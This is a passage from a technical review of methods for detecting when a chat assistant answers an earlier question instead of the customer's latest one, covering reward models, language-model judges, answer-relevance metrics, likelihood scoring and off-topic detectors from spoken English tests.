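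They also built a dataset that resembles the mirrored pairs suggested above. They took pairs from SHP and added a copy of each with the preference reversed and an instruction at the end of the prompt, asking for a response that was as long or as short as possible, whichever favored the response that had originally lost. Both responses stayed the same, so a model could satisfy both labels only by using the prompt. Ordinary training on this data gave a small Llama model a RewardBench average of 46.4 percent, compared with 52.0 percent for training on the original pairs alone. The model came to favor the responses that had originally lost rather than learning when each should win, apparently because length made the reversed pairs easier to learn. Prioritizing pairs with a small prompt-free gap brought the average back to 51.6 percent. All three averages are close to chance, so they are weak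 evidence of how good the models were. The result still matters for training on sibling questions, because the replies need to be similar in length and style or the model may learn from those differences instead.

The test closest to a conversation used MT-Bench, in which a chatbot answers a question and then a follow-up. The researchers trained chatbots on preferences from each reward model. Compared with ordinary training, their method raised the score for the first answer from 7.83 to 8.44 and the score for the follow-up from 6.51 to 8.03. RRM scored 7.46 on the follow-up. The larger gain on the follow-up is encouraging because that answer has to respond to the latest message in a conversation. However, the scores measure overall quality, so they could rise because of better reasoning or writing even if the chatbot answers the wrong question just as often.

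### Predicting the prompt from the response

CARP, a method by Lu and colleagues, is based on the idea that if a response addresses its prompt, a program should be able to roughly infer the prompt from the response alone. CARP uses this idea to train a reward model, while other methods of inferring the question from the answer can serve as detectors.

The first step is to train a decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them written by different language models. Llama 3 8B converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A sparse autoencoder describes each response by its 192 most active features, and the decoder learns to predict the prompt's embedding from these features. Having four responses per prompt should help the decoder ignore wording and tone, which vary, and learn from the content the responses share.

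The alignment score is the squared error of that prediction. For a response with features $u$ and a prompt with embedding $x$, it is

$$s(u,x)=\lVert Lu+b-x\rVert^2$$

where $L$ and $b$ are what the decoder has learned. A lower score means a better match. The score then enters the Bradley-Terry loss for the chosen response $c$ and the rejected response $r$:

$$-\log\sigma\big((r_c-r_r)+k\,(s_c-s_r)\big)$$

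Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses, $s_c$ and $s_r$ are their alignment scores, and $k$ sets the weight of the alignment scores. If the chosen response matches the prompt better, the second term is negative, and the reward model needs a larger gap between the two rewards to reach the same loss. If the rejected response matches better, the pair has less influence on training. The first pass through the data uses the ordinary loss, and the second adds the alignment term.

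With the published settings, the term seems to act more like a switch than a gradual adjustment. For the larger Gemma model, $k$ is 64,000. If the two rewards are equal and the alignment scores differ by 0.0001, the pair has 99.8 percent of its maximum influence when the chosen response matches better and 0.2 percent when the rejected one does. In a published example about tacos, the scores of an answer and its wordier rewrite differ by 0.0054, over fifty times as much. If the scores used in training are on the same scale, CARP largely ignores pairs where the decoder scores the rejected response even slightly higher than the chosen one.

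The researchers tested the decoder on 300 pairs of responses. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite each chosen response to be longer or more flattering without changing its content. The decoder gave the original a better alignment score than the rewrite 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 79.3 percent for a decoder trained on the same prompts without the extra responses to each one. The decoder trained with the extra responses scored the chosen response better than the rejected one only 48.7 percent of the time, which is about chance.

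Lu and colleagues take the second result as a sign that the score adds something human preferences don't. This is reasonable, because a rejected response usually addresses the same prompt and may have been rejected for another reason, such as a factual error. But an original and its rewrite also answer the same question, so the 87.7 percent shows that the decoder detects padding and flattery, not that it can recognize an answer to a different question.

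There is also reason to doubt that it could do so in the shop. A perfect decoder would use the refund reply to predict the embedding of a conversation that ends with the refund question. Its error would be the squared distance between that embedding and the embedding of the same conversation ending with the kettle question. That distance might be small because the two conversations share nearly all their text. The embedding comes from the last position in the prompt, which could make it more sensitive to the final question, but somebody would have to measure this. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they trained and tested CARP mainly on single-turn prompts.

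CARP raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.22 to 86.83 percent. Most of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 82.9 to 89.9 percent, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 96.4 to 94.7 percent. On the smaller Gemma model, RRM scored slightly higher than CARP overall.

A more relevant test compared two long rewrites of a good response, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter model preferred the on-topic version 50.0 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. CARP raised this to 64.2 percent, and raised the smaller model's rate from 39.8 to 56.4 percent. That is a real improvement, but the larger model still failed to prefer the on-topic version more than a third of the time. The drift is also milder than a misdirected answer, because the drifting version can still answer the question. In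 the printed example, the question is why the Kardashians are famous, and the drifting version answers it before moving on to how social media has changed celebrity.

Refusals such as "I can't help with that" often contain little about the request, which leaves CARP's decoder little to use, so they look off topic, while a harmful answer that follows the request closely looks well matched. To reduce this problem, CARP switches off the alignment term when the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.005, which happens in about 7 percent of training pairs. On the smaller model, this threshold gave a safety accuracy of 79.1 percent, compared with 65.7 percent with a threshold of 1.0. Ordinary training did better, at 83.2 percent.

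The same problem could affect honest replies in the shop. "I don't know yet, let me ask" doesn't mention kettles or deliveries, so CARP might rate it a worse match for the conversation than a confident sentence about banks and working days. Human raters already tend to penalize refusals heavily, and the alignment score could add to the penalty. It might help to encourage assistants to name the issue they can't resolve, as in "I can't see a delivery date for the kettle yet."

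### Ratings instead of preferences

The training objective can also change how strongly scores depend on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained versions of Qwen3 1.7B on the same 6,667 response pairs from HelpSteer2. One version learned from preferences through the Bradley-Terry loss, and another learned by regression to predict each response's helpfulness rating separately. They trained each version five times and ran a wrong-prompt test with random prompts. The average mismatch penalty was about 2.8 standard deviations for regression and 2.0 for Bradley-Terry.

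Two other versions suggest that the ratings matter more than the choice between regression and Bradley-Terry. One used regression with only two target values, 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected response. The other used a Bradley-Terry loss that required a larger reward gap when the ratings were further apart. The table gives the average penalties.

| Method | Trained with graded ratings | Trained only on which response won |
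|---|---|---|
| Regression | 2.76 | 1.95 |
| Bradley-Terry | 2.60 | 2.01 |

Both methods had penalties of about 2 when trained only on which response won, and well above 2 when also trained on the ratings. The evidence is weaker for Bradley-Terry, since its five runs with ratings ranged from 2.24 to 3.00. Ratings may increase the penalty because a very low rating can show that a response failed its prompt badly, whereas a preference shows only that it lost to another response.

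The regression and Bradley-Terry models both chose the better of two responses to the same prompt about 75 percent of the time on held-out pairs. Ordinary accuracy tests would therefore not show the difference in their penalties. The similar accuracies are also a reason not to expect too much from ratings. The researchers didn't test these models on sibling questions.

Ratings have another advantage, which is that they help to fix the offsets between prompts that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined. For several responses to one prompt, the average squared error in predicting the ratings splits into two parts:

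$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+\bar e^{\,2}$$

Here $e_j$ is the reward given to response $j$ minus its human rating, and $\bar e$ is the average of these errors. The first part measures how well the model captures the differences between responses. The second measures whether its scores for that prompt are too high or too low overall.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models with and without the second part, this time on groups of four responses from the older HelpSteer collection. They then used each model to select the best 30 percent of responses across 1,123 new prompts. Including the second part raised the average human rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but lowered accuracy within a prompt from 76.1 to 75.3 percent. Training on ratings this way might therefore help a shop flag weak replies across many conversations.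 It would not help the shop choose between the refund reply and the kettle reply in a single conversation, because the offset cancels out.

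## Language models as judges of whether the question was answered

A reward model only returns a number, but a language-model judge follows written instructions, so a developer can tell it to check whether a reply says when the kettle will arrive. Evaluators usually ask the judge more broadly how good the reply is. Under that instruction, early judges often chose a well-written answer to a similar question over a plainer answer to the right one. Clearer instructions helped a great deal in one study but not enough in another.

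### What the judge sees

A judge receives an instruction, some or all of the conversation, and either one reply to rate or two to compare. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which introduced MT-Bench, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) also tried giving the judge a reference answer. The judge usually writes a short explanation before its verdict.

In a long conversation, the judge can check the reply against the wrong message. If it interprets "And when will it arrive?" as a question about the refund, as the assistant did, it will approve the refund date. It can also reward fluency and detail, which the usual instructions include as criteria alongside relevance. Or it can generate its own answer and accept any reply that looks similar. Without the courier's records, for example, a judge might estimate that the kettle will take a few days, and "by Friday" fits that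 estimate.

### Looking up the wrong message

Each MT-Bench conversation has two questions, so comparing two assistants means showing the judge two questions and four answers. Zheng and colleagues first used a separate prompt for each question and its answers. The judge then had trouble finding the earlier answer that a follow-up question referred to.

In one example, a user asked for five ideas for turning famous artworks into activities for children, then asked for "a concrete plan for your second example". Assistant A wrote a plan for its second idea, which was based on Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*. The other assistant's second idea was based on the *Mona Lisa*. GPT-4, acting as the judge, wrongly decided that the user wanted the *Mona Lisa* plan and marked Assistant A down. This was a false alarm, because Assistant A had answered the question it was asked.

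Zheng and colleagues report that putting both complete conversations in a single prompt greatly reduced these errors, but they give no figures. They also describe telling the judge to focus on the second question. The prompt they print for comparing two conversations omits that instruction, so anyone copying the prompt would need to add it.

A judge's overall agreement with people may not reveal such mistakes. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85 percent of comparisons for the second question, the same as for the first. But a judge could misread a few references to earlier turns and still score well, because most comparisons don't depend on those references.

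### Good answers to a neighbouring instruction

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tested more directly whether judges notice an answer to the wrong question. Their benchmark, LLMBar, contains 419 pairs of responses, each with one response that follows the instruction and one that does not. In the 134 "Neighbor" pairs, the wrong response is an answer to a different but similar instruction. The researchers made these pairs as follows:

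1. Take an instruction from a dataset and find the most similar other instruction in it, excluding any that are too close in meaning.
2. Have a weak model, a version of LLaMA-7B, answer the original instruction.
3. For the wrong response, take the dataset's existing answer to the similar instruction, which a person or a stronger model wrote.
4. Show the pair to four judges based on ChatGPT, in both orders, and discard it if most of the eight verdicts are correct.
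5. Check the remaining pairs by hand, and correct or remove any without a clear right answer.

People found the choices clear. Two team members who did not know the intended answers agreed on 94 percent of a sample of 80 pairs from the whole benchmark. Given a plain instruction to pick the better response, GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5 percent of ordinary pairs but only 64.2 percent of Neighbor pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent.

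Zeng and colleagues then tried several other prompts. One added general rules, such as "prioritize evaluating whether the output honestly executes the instruction". Others kept the rules and added another step. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, averaged over both orders of the responses, and how often it chose the same response in both orders.

| Prompt | Ordinary pairs | Neighbor pairs | Same choice in both orders, Neighbor |
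|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.5% | 64.2% | 89.6% |
| Rules | 95.5% | 78.7% | 93.3% |
| Rules, with reasoning before the verdict | 94.5% | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Rules, with a final decision if the two orders disagree | 94.0% | 78.7% | 99.3% |
| Rules, with the judge's own answer for comparison | 95.5% | 80.6% | 89.6% |
| Rules, with criteria the judge writes for this instruction | 93.0% | 83.2% | 93.3% |
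| Rules, criteria and the judge's own answer | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.8% |

The rules alone raised Neighbor accuracy by 14.5 points, which is too large a gain to be due to chance. Differences of two or three points between prompts could be, with only 134 pairs. Asking for reasoning first didn't help, and the researchers saw that the reasoning was often biased toward the response with better surface quality.

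Showing the judge the responses in both orders is a common precaution, but it would miss most of these errors. Under the plain prompt, GPT-4 changed its choice when the order was swapped in 10.4 percent of Neighbor pairs, and each of those pairs counts as half right. It must therefore have been right in both orders in 59.0 percent of pairs and wrong in both in 30.6 percent. The prompt that reconciled the two orders made the verdicts almost perfectly consistent, but no more accurate than the rules alone.

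Two reward models from 2023 chose correctly on only 18 and 38 percent of the Neighbor pairs, which is worse than guessing. One would expect this if they were rewarding good writing, since the wrong response usually came from the better writer.

These scores don't show how often a judge would miss a misdirected answer in the shop conversation. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and the filtering kept only pairs that another model from the same company had judged wrongly. The shop conversation is also easier to judge because in ordinary pairs of replies, the wrong answer would not always be the better written one. But it is harder in another respect, because it also contains the refund question, while a judge of a Neighbor pair is given only the instruction that the response should follow.

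### Ratings under a random prompt

Later judges notice most answers that belong to an unrelated prompt, even when nobody asks them to check. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran their wrong-prompt test on three open models acting as judges, with responses from the HelpSteer collection. The judges rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers scored each response with the average rating that the judge's probabilities implied:

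$$s=\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\,P(k)$$

Here $P(k)$ is the probability that the judge gives the rating $k$. If the judge has a 90 percent chance of giving a 5 and otherwise gives a 4, the score is 4.9. If the chance of a 5 is 60 percent, the score is 4.6, although 5 is still the most likely rating.

| Judge | Own prompt scored highest | Mismatch penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 2.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 94% | 2.92 |
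| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 2.06 |

Random guessing would score 20 percent, and most of the trained reward models reached 97 to 99 percent on the same data. The largest of the three judges was the most reliable even though its scores fell the least under a wrong prompt, because a drop can be small and still occur nearly every time.

The researchers did not run the judges on the related-task prompts, so these percentages say little about two questions from one conversation.

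Ratings can also be too coarse to separate two decent replies. If a judge gives both the refund reply and the kettle reply a 5, its ratings don't show which one answers the question. On HelpSteer2, Qwen3's most likely rating was 5 for 55 percent of responses, and the smaller Llama's was 5 for 77 percent. Averaging repeated ratings only partly solves this. With ten ratings per HelpSteer response, Claude Sonnet 5.5's averages were still tied for 36 percent of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, and Claude Haiku 5.5's for 27 percent.

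### Judges of whole conversations

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 more recent models on longer material. Each judge compared two conversations about the same document, one of which contained a single deliberate flaw. It had to identify the better conversation, the turn containing the flaw, and the flaw's type from a list of seven. It got credit only if all three answers were right, so a judge that picked the better conversation for its style alone would usually fail.

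The researchers rated judges and conversation pairs on one Elo scale, the system used for chess players. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959, and gpt-oss-20b came last with 762. For a judge rated $J$ and a conversation pair rated $D$, the chance of full credit is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(D-J)/400}}$$

On a pair rated halfway between those two judges, Gemini would get full credit about 97 percent of the time and gpt-oss-20b about 3 percent.

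Two of the flaws resemble misdirected answers. One is evasion, where the assistant avoids the point and leaves out the facts the user needs. The other is answering one interpretation of an ambiguous question without checking what the user meant. Neither requires the assistant to answer a different open question, so the results don't give a detection rate for that error.

The results do show a risk of false alarms. Weaker judges chose evasion far too often, the worst of them 41.6 percentage points more often than it occurred. They correspondingly under-reported unnecessary refusals and failures to ask for clarification. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices stayed within 2 points of the true share for every type.

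Even a moderate false-alarm rate would be a problem in the shop if misdirected answers were rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 replies are misdirected, and a judge catches 45 of them but also flags 10 percent of the other 950. The judge raises 140 alarms, and only about a third are correct.

The judges' rankings also depend on which model writes the test. GPT-5.5 generated the conversations and came second as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. Anyone building their own test should therefore use different models to write the misdirected replies and to judge them.

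*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on a judge in everyday use in an automated food and drink ordering system. The researchers read the conversations in full and compared the problems they found with those the judge reported. In one batch, the judge caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, the automatic check flagged none of 100 rounds, although human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects.

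The judge reliably caught errors visible within one turn, such as a made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language. It missed errors that depended on earlier turns, such as mistakes about what was in the customer's cart or references to something no longer current. These outdated references are similar to the error in the shop. But the judge's instructions covered only intent, brand voice and personalization, so a judge with better instructions might have found more.

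Training a cheaper judge to imitate a stronger one would not necessarily fix such blind spots, because a faithful copy would also miss the problems the stronger judge misses. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, describes judges that agree with the stronger model they were trained to imitate more than 90 percent of the time, which is useful if that model is right. The survey also notes that a judge's reliability can drift over the course of an adversarial conversation, though the shop's customer isn't adversarial.

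### Wording the judge's instructions

A developer could ask the judge to rate overall quality, ask it only whether the reply answers the target question, repeat that question beside the reply, or make the judge first name the question the reply answers. None of these studies compares all four designs on the same conversations. Overall quality is the usual choice, and GPT-4's score of 64.2 percent on Neighbor pairs shows how it can fail.

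The most obvious alternative is to ask the judge only whether the target question was answered. The closest measured result is the 14.5-point gain from adding rules to GPT-4's prompt, but GPT-4 was still choosing the better of two responses. For the shop, the instruction could be "Does this reply tell the customer when the replacement kettle will arrive? Ignore tone, detail and general helpfulness." The judge should be able to answer "yes", "partly", "no, and it openly admits this" or "no, but it presents itself as an answer". Otherwise it would put an honest "I can't see a date yet" in the same category as the misdirected reply. This exact wording is untested.

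*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* offers some evidence that a judge can score relevance separately from quality. Its judge compared responses on quality and, in a separate comparison, on whether they stayed on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 comparisons and agreed with 74 of the judge's verdicts on quality and 75 on topic. However, agreement on topic could be high simply because most of the responses were on topic and the comparison was a tie. The refund reply would also pass an on-topic test, since the customer did ask about the refund.

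These studies also did not test repeating the target question beside the reply. It might help, since keeping the question on screen helped debate audiences remember it. The *Mona Lisa* error is a reason to add the repeated question to the full conversation rather than replace the conversation with it. The repeated question should make sense by itself, so "When will the replacement kettle arrive?" is better than "When will it arrive?" But if whoever writes it misidentifies the target, the judge will check every reply against the wrong question.

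None of these studies tested having the judge state which question a response answered before judging it. Zheng and colleagues tried a related idea, having GPT-4 solve a problem before judging answers to it. They used ten maths questions, each judged twice with the answers in different orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 judgements. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate step, without seeing the assistants' answers, and then used its solution as a reference for judging.

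The separate step probably helped because GPT-4 otherwise tended to copy mistakes from the answers in front of it. Similarly, a judge that knows the target question could just repeat it when asked which question the reply answers. To avoid that, a developer could show the judge the reply and the list of open questions without marking the target, then compare its choice with the target. The developer should also let the judge choose more than one question, or none, because some replies answer two questions and others, such as "by Friday", don't contain enough information to tell.

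More elaborate prompts may not make an unsuitable model a good judge. Tang and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4.7's mistakes and wrote four new prompts to correct them, using hints about the types of flaw, explicit comparison, decision rules or step-by-step reasoning. None made it as accurate as the older Opus 4.6 was with the original prompt. They conclude that changing the judge works better than changing the prompt. One model may be too little evidence for such a general conclusion, especially since Opus 4.7's ranking depended so much on who wrote the conversations. They also suspect that Opus 4.7 spent too little time reasoning before its verdicts, which a developer might be able to change without replacing the model.

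## Recovering the question from the answer

A reply often contains enough information to show which question it answers. A detector can infer that question without access to the target question, then compare the two. Readers did so in the pretest for the debate experiments, and CARP's decoder does something similar with embeddings. From the kettle reply, the detector should recover the question about the refund, which doesn't match the customer's last message.

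### Generating questions from the reply

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, used this idea to score systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Their answer relevance score works as follows:

1. Give a language model the reply and the instruction "Generate a question for the given answer", and collect $n$ questions.
2. Convert the original question $q$ and each generated question $q_i$ into embeddings, $e(q)$ and $e(q_i)$.
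3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the original question's embedding and each of the others.
4. Average the results.

$$\text{AR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e(q)\cdot e(q_i)}{\lVert e(q)\rVert\,\lVert e(q_i)\rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The Ragas documentation page *Response Relevancy* gives three as the default number of generated questions and explains that the score ignores factual accuracy. Ignoring accuracy suits the purpose here, because an answer that gives the wrong delivery date for the kettle still responds to the question about the kettle.

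To validate the score, Es and colleagues had ChatGPT write one question about each of 50 Wikipedia pages, answer it, and then answer it again "in an incomplete manner". Their score was higher for the answer that human annotators considered more relevant 78 percent of the time. Asking ChatGPT to rate each answer from 0 to 10 matched the annotators' choice 52 percent of the time, and asking it to choose between the answers matched 40 percent of the time. The two annotators agreed with each other about 90 percent of the time. With only 50 pairs, the true figure for the score could be from about 65 to 87 percent.

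Both answers in each pair addressed the same question, so the test shows how well the score detects missing information, not whether it detects an answer to another question. Later comparisons have the same gap. *ARES* (2023) trained language models as judges and beat Ragas by an average of 14.4 percentage points in answer-relevance accuracy. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, compared metrics from Ragas and three other libraries with human scores for one system's responses to 96 business questions. Brabant warns that, with only one system, a metric could match the human scores fairly well without looking at the responses. It could do so by measuring only how easy each question was, because easy questions tend to get better responses. Comparing several responses to the same question avoids this problem.

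In the shop example, the method can fail at the first step. If the assistant leaves out the clause about banks and says only "It will arrive by Friday," the generated question would probably be "When will it arrive?", which fits both the refund and the kettle. Its embedding might even be closer to that of the kettle question, since both contain the word "arrive", while the customer asked when the refund would "reach my bank".

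If the reply includes the clause about banks, the model might generate "When will my refund arrive?" This identifies the right item, but it still resembles the kettle question because both are about when something will arrive. Suppose its similarity is 0.93 to the refund question and 0.84 to the kettle question. A developer who accepts every reply with a score above 0.8 would accept this one as an answer to the kettle question. Choosing the open question closest to the generated one would identify the refund question instead. None of these studies tests this simple change.

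With the whole conversation as input, the question generator could more easily replace "it" with "the refund" or "the kettle". But the input would also include the customer's last question, which the generator might simply repeat.

Replies that answer two questions cause a different problem. From "The kettle comes on Thursday and the refund on Friday", the model might generate one question about the kettle, one about the refund and one about both. Averaging the similarities lowers the score for the kettle question, although the reply answers it completely. A developer could use the highest similarity instead, or split the reply first. *Advancing Automated Speaking Assessment Leveraging Multifaceted Relevance and Grammar Information* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to divide a spoken response into a segment for each question before scoring relevance. Splitting would work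 well here because the reply names both items, but with "It will arrive by Friday" the model would still have to match the sentence to a question.

The score also heavily penalizes noncommittal replies. According to NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which documents a reimplementation of the Ragas metric, the score is 0 if the model flags all its generations as noncommittal. "I can't see a delivery date for the kettle yet" could therefore score lower than the misdirected reply. Brabant's human raters used a more suitable scale. On it, "I don't know" gets 3 out of 5 even when the documents contain the answer, a factually wrong response gets 2, and an off-topic response gets 1.

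### Comparing how probable the reply is under each question

A second method uses the questions that the customer actually asked, so the language model doesn't have to write any. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word. A developer can therefore put one of the open questions last in the conversation, add the reply, and sum the log-probabilities of the reply's words:

$$\log P(r\mid h,q)=\sum_t \log P(w_t\mid h,q,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

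Here $r$ is the reply, made up of the words $w_1, w_2$ and so on, $h$ is the earlier conversation, and $q$ is the question placed last. After repeating this for every open question, the developer can apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(q_i\mid r,h)=\frac{\pi_i\,P(r\mid h,q_i)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,P(r\mid h,q_j)}$$

The prior $\pi_i$ is the probability that the reply answers question $i$, before anyone reads the reply. The result is the posterior, the same probability after taking the reply into account.

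Suppose the original kettle reply, including the clause about banks, has the following log-likelihoods. The numbers are made up, and the logarithms are natural.

| Question | Log-likelihood | Posterior with equal priors | Posterior with a prior of 0.9 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refund | −22 | 99.3% | 89.2% |
| B: kettle | −27 | 0.7% | 10.8% |
| C: address | −41 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The difference of 5 between A and B means that the reply is $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable after the refund question as after the kettle question. With equal priors, this makes A nearly certain. But the customer has just asked about the kettle, so we can reasonably expect an answer about the kettle. A prior of 0.9 for B and 0.05 for each of the others favors B over A by 18 to 1. After combining this prior with the factor of 148, the odds still favor A by about 8 to 1.

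A prior of 0.9 assumes that one reply in ten answers a question other than the latest. If only one in a hundred did, with the 0.01 split equally between A and C, the same reply would give A a posterior of only 43 percent. The wording must therefore provide stronger evidence when misdirected answers are rarer.

In this example, most of that evidence would come from the word "banks". Without the clause, the log-likelihoods might be −10.5 for A and −10 for B, which gives A 38 percent with equal priors and much less with a prior that favors B. Generic replies provide even less evidence. "Thanks for your patience, we're looking into it" is about equally probable after any of the questions, so the posterior stays close to the prior. A developer who started with a prior of 0.9 for the kettle would end with a posterior of about 0.9, although the reply doesn't answer anything.

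The posteriors also must add up to 100 percent. A reply that fully answers both A and B could get 50 percent for each, and so could a short reply that might answer either. Adding "both" and "neither" as possibilities would help, but the developer would need a way to calculate how probable the reply is in each case.

Using a chatbot's underlying model for this can also make the error harder to detect. If the model tends to return to old questions, it may assign a fairly high probability to a reply about the refund even when the kettle question comes last, which would narrow the gap between A and B. Removing the refund question from the conversation might widen the gap again, but it could also remove information needed to interpret the reply.

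### Mutual information

Some measures of dialogue quality use a closely related calculation. Guo, Huang and Kong (2026), in *PMIScore*, measure engagement by pointwise mutual information, which shows how much more probable a reply is after a particular context $c$ than in general:

$$\text{PMI}(r;c)=\log\frac{P(r\mid c)}{P(r)}$$

Dividing by $P(r)$ doesn't change which open question scores highest, because the reply, and therefore $P(r)$, is the same for each question. If $\log P(r)$ were −30 in the shop example, the three scores would be 8, 3 and −11, and A would still score 5 more than B.

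The division does help when comparing different replies. A generic reply is common after every question, so it always scores close to zero, while a specific reply can score well above zero. This could help a developer recognize that a reply thanking the customer for their patience answers none of the questions. Without the division, long replies would also score worse than short ones because every extra word lowers the total probability.

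Guo and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a small network on real and mismatched pairs of contexts and replies. The network gives each pair a positive number $D$, and training tries to maximise the average of $\log D$ over real pairs minus the average of $D$ over mismatched pairs. For a pair that has probability $p$ among the real pairs and $m$ among the mismatched pairs, the network has to maximise

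$$p\log D-mD$$

This is greatest when $D=p/m$. If the mismatched pairs combine contexts and replies at random, the logarithm of $D$ is the pointwise mutual information.

What the score measures therefore depends on the mismatched pairs used in training. In the tests on real dialogues, each mismatched reply had only a 10 percent chance of coming from the same dialogue and otherwise came from anywhere in the collection. A network trained this way mostly learns whether a reply suits the conversation in general. As with reward models, mismatched replies from the same conversation would probably be more useful for training.

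The same mixture makes the test too easy for this purpose. Guo and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen real pair scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatched one. A network that always rejected replies from other dialogues but guessed at random on replies from the same dialogue would still have an AUC of

$$0.9\times1+0.1\times0.5=0.95$$

### Off-topic detectors in speaking tests

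Spoken English tests provide more direct evidence of how well a program can match answers to questions. Some candidates recite a memorized answer whatever the question is, and automatic graders that mainly assess fluency and pronunciation could give them a good score. Real examples of such answers are rare, so researchers train and test their detectors mostly on genuine responses paired with the wrong questions.

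In *Off-topic Response Detection for Spontaneous Spoken English Assessment*, Malinin, Van Dalen and colleagues (2016) used a version of the likelihood method. They trained a language model on about 202,000 responses from a business English test. The model also received a list of numbers representing each question's topic, derived from example responses. The system ranked the topics by how probable each made a new response, and flagged the response if the actual question's topic wasn't near the top.

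They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of off-topic responses the system misses equals the share of good responses it wrongly flags. It was 4.5 percent when the off-topic responses came from anywhere in the test and 5.0 percent when they came from the same section as the question. These rates are impressive because the speech recognition software got nearly a third of the words wrong. But one section asks five questions about a single situation, such as organizing a stall at a trade fair, and the researchers didn't count confusions between those five as mistakes. Of all the test's questions, those are the most like the shop's sibling questions.

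The system also needs example responses to every question, which a shop wouldn't have for questions customers phrase themselves. *An attention based model for off-topic spontaneous spoken response detection* (Malinin, Knill and colleagues, 2017) removes this requirement by giving a neural network the question as well as the response. The network weights the words in the response according to the question, then estimates the probability that the response is relevant. It scores each question separately, so a reply that answers two questions can score highly for both.

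Its AUC was 0.95 with random wrong questions and 0.90 with wrong questions from the same section. Training it on five wrong questions per response instead of one raised these figures to 0.97 and 0.95. Taking all the training questions that were wrong from the same section changed them only slightly, to 0.95 and 0.96. This suggests that using more wrong questions can matter more than choosing difficult ones, at least when a section covers many subjects.

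Off-topic responses are harder to detect when the question is new, meaning absent from the training data. *Gated Convolutional Bidirectional Attention-based Model for Off-topic Spoken Response Detection* (Zha, Li and Lin, 2020) describes a detector trained on responses from an app for practising the IELTS speaking test. *Complementary Systems for Off-Topic Spoken Response Detection* (Raina, Gales and Knill, 2020) combines two detectors. One builds on the 2017 network and also compares a new question with those in the training data. The other measures the similarity between each important word in the question and each important word in the response, then arranges the results in a grid for an image-recognition network to process. All three teams tested their detectors on new questions.

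| Detector | Measure | Questions seen in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malinin and colleagues, 2017 | AUC | 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.78 |
| Zha and colleagues | Off-topic responses caught | 88.2% | 69.1% |
| Raina and colleagues | Off-topic responses caught | 83.9% | 63.5% |

The last two rows use different limits on false alarms. Zha and colleagues set the cutoff for each question so that the detector accepted at least 99.9 percent of good responses. This standard is strict, but setting the cutoff requires a collection of good responses to every question, including new ones. Their detector originally caught 45.0 percent of off-topic responses to new questions. Adding scrambled versions of the wrong responses to the training data raised this to 69.1 percent.

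For new questions, 87.5 percent of the responses that Raina and colleagues' system flagged were off-topic. Half of the responses in their test were off-topic, which implies that the system also flagged about 9 percent of the on-topic ones. When Zha and colleagues checked about 5,000 responses from their app's paid service, only 1.3 percent were off-topic. At that rate, the system would catch about 8 of the 13 off-topic responses in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 90 others.

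Raina and colleagues found that, among the ten new questions with the most responses, the system did worse on those furthest from any training question. This distance accounted for about 74 percent of the variation in performance. A shop could use the same measure to decide which kinds of question need more training examples.

Short replies would be a bigger obstacle. Zha and colleagues removed all responses of 15 words or fewer, and for one part of the test they removed all those of 50 words or fewer. The original kettle reply has 13 words, so it would have been removed. In the 2017 study, the AUC with random wrong questions was 0.88 for the least proficient speakers and 0.97 for the most proficient. The researchers attribute the difference to the less proficient speakers' simpler answers and to poorer transcription. Written chat avoids the transcription errors, but its replies can be very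 simple.

Shared vocabulary could also produce false matches in the word grid. Raina and colleagues first remove common words such as "it" and "will", which would reduce "It will arrive by Friday" to "arrive" and "Friday". Since "arrive" also appears in the customer's question about the kettle, the refund reply would look like a good match for that question.

Irrelevant answers can also be hard to detect when the question is broad. Zha and colleagues found that their detector tended to accept off-topic responses to "what do you do in your spare time", because so many subjects could be relevant. A similarly broad question for the shop would be "What is happening with my purchases?"

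### A recent test with closely related questions

In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) ran one of the few recent tests that separate closely related questions from distant ones. Their system scores written answers about how to handle difficult situations at work or in college, such as a dispute between two leaders of a group project. It uses versions of GPT-5 to check for evidence of the skill each question assesses, and a statistical model to convert the results into a score from 1 to 5.

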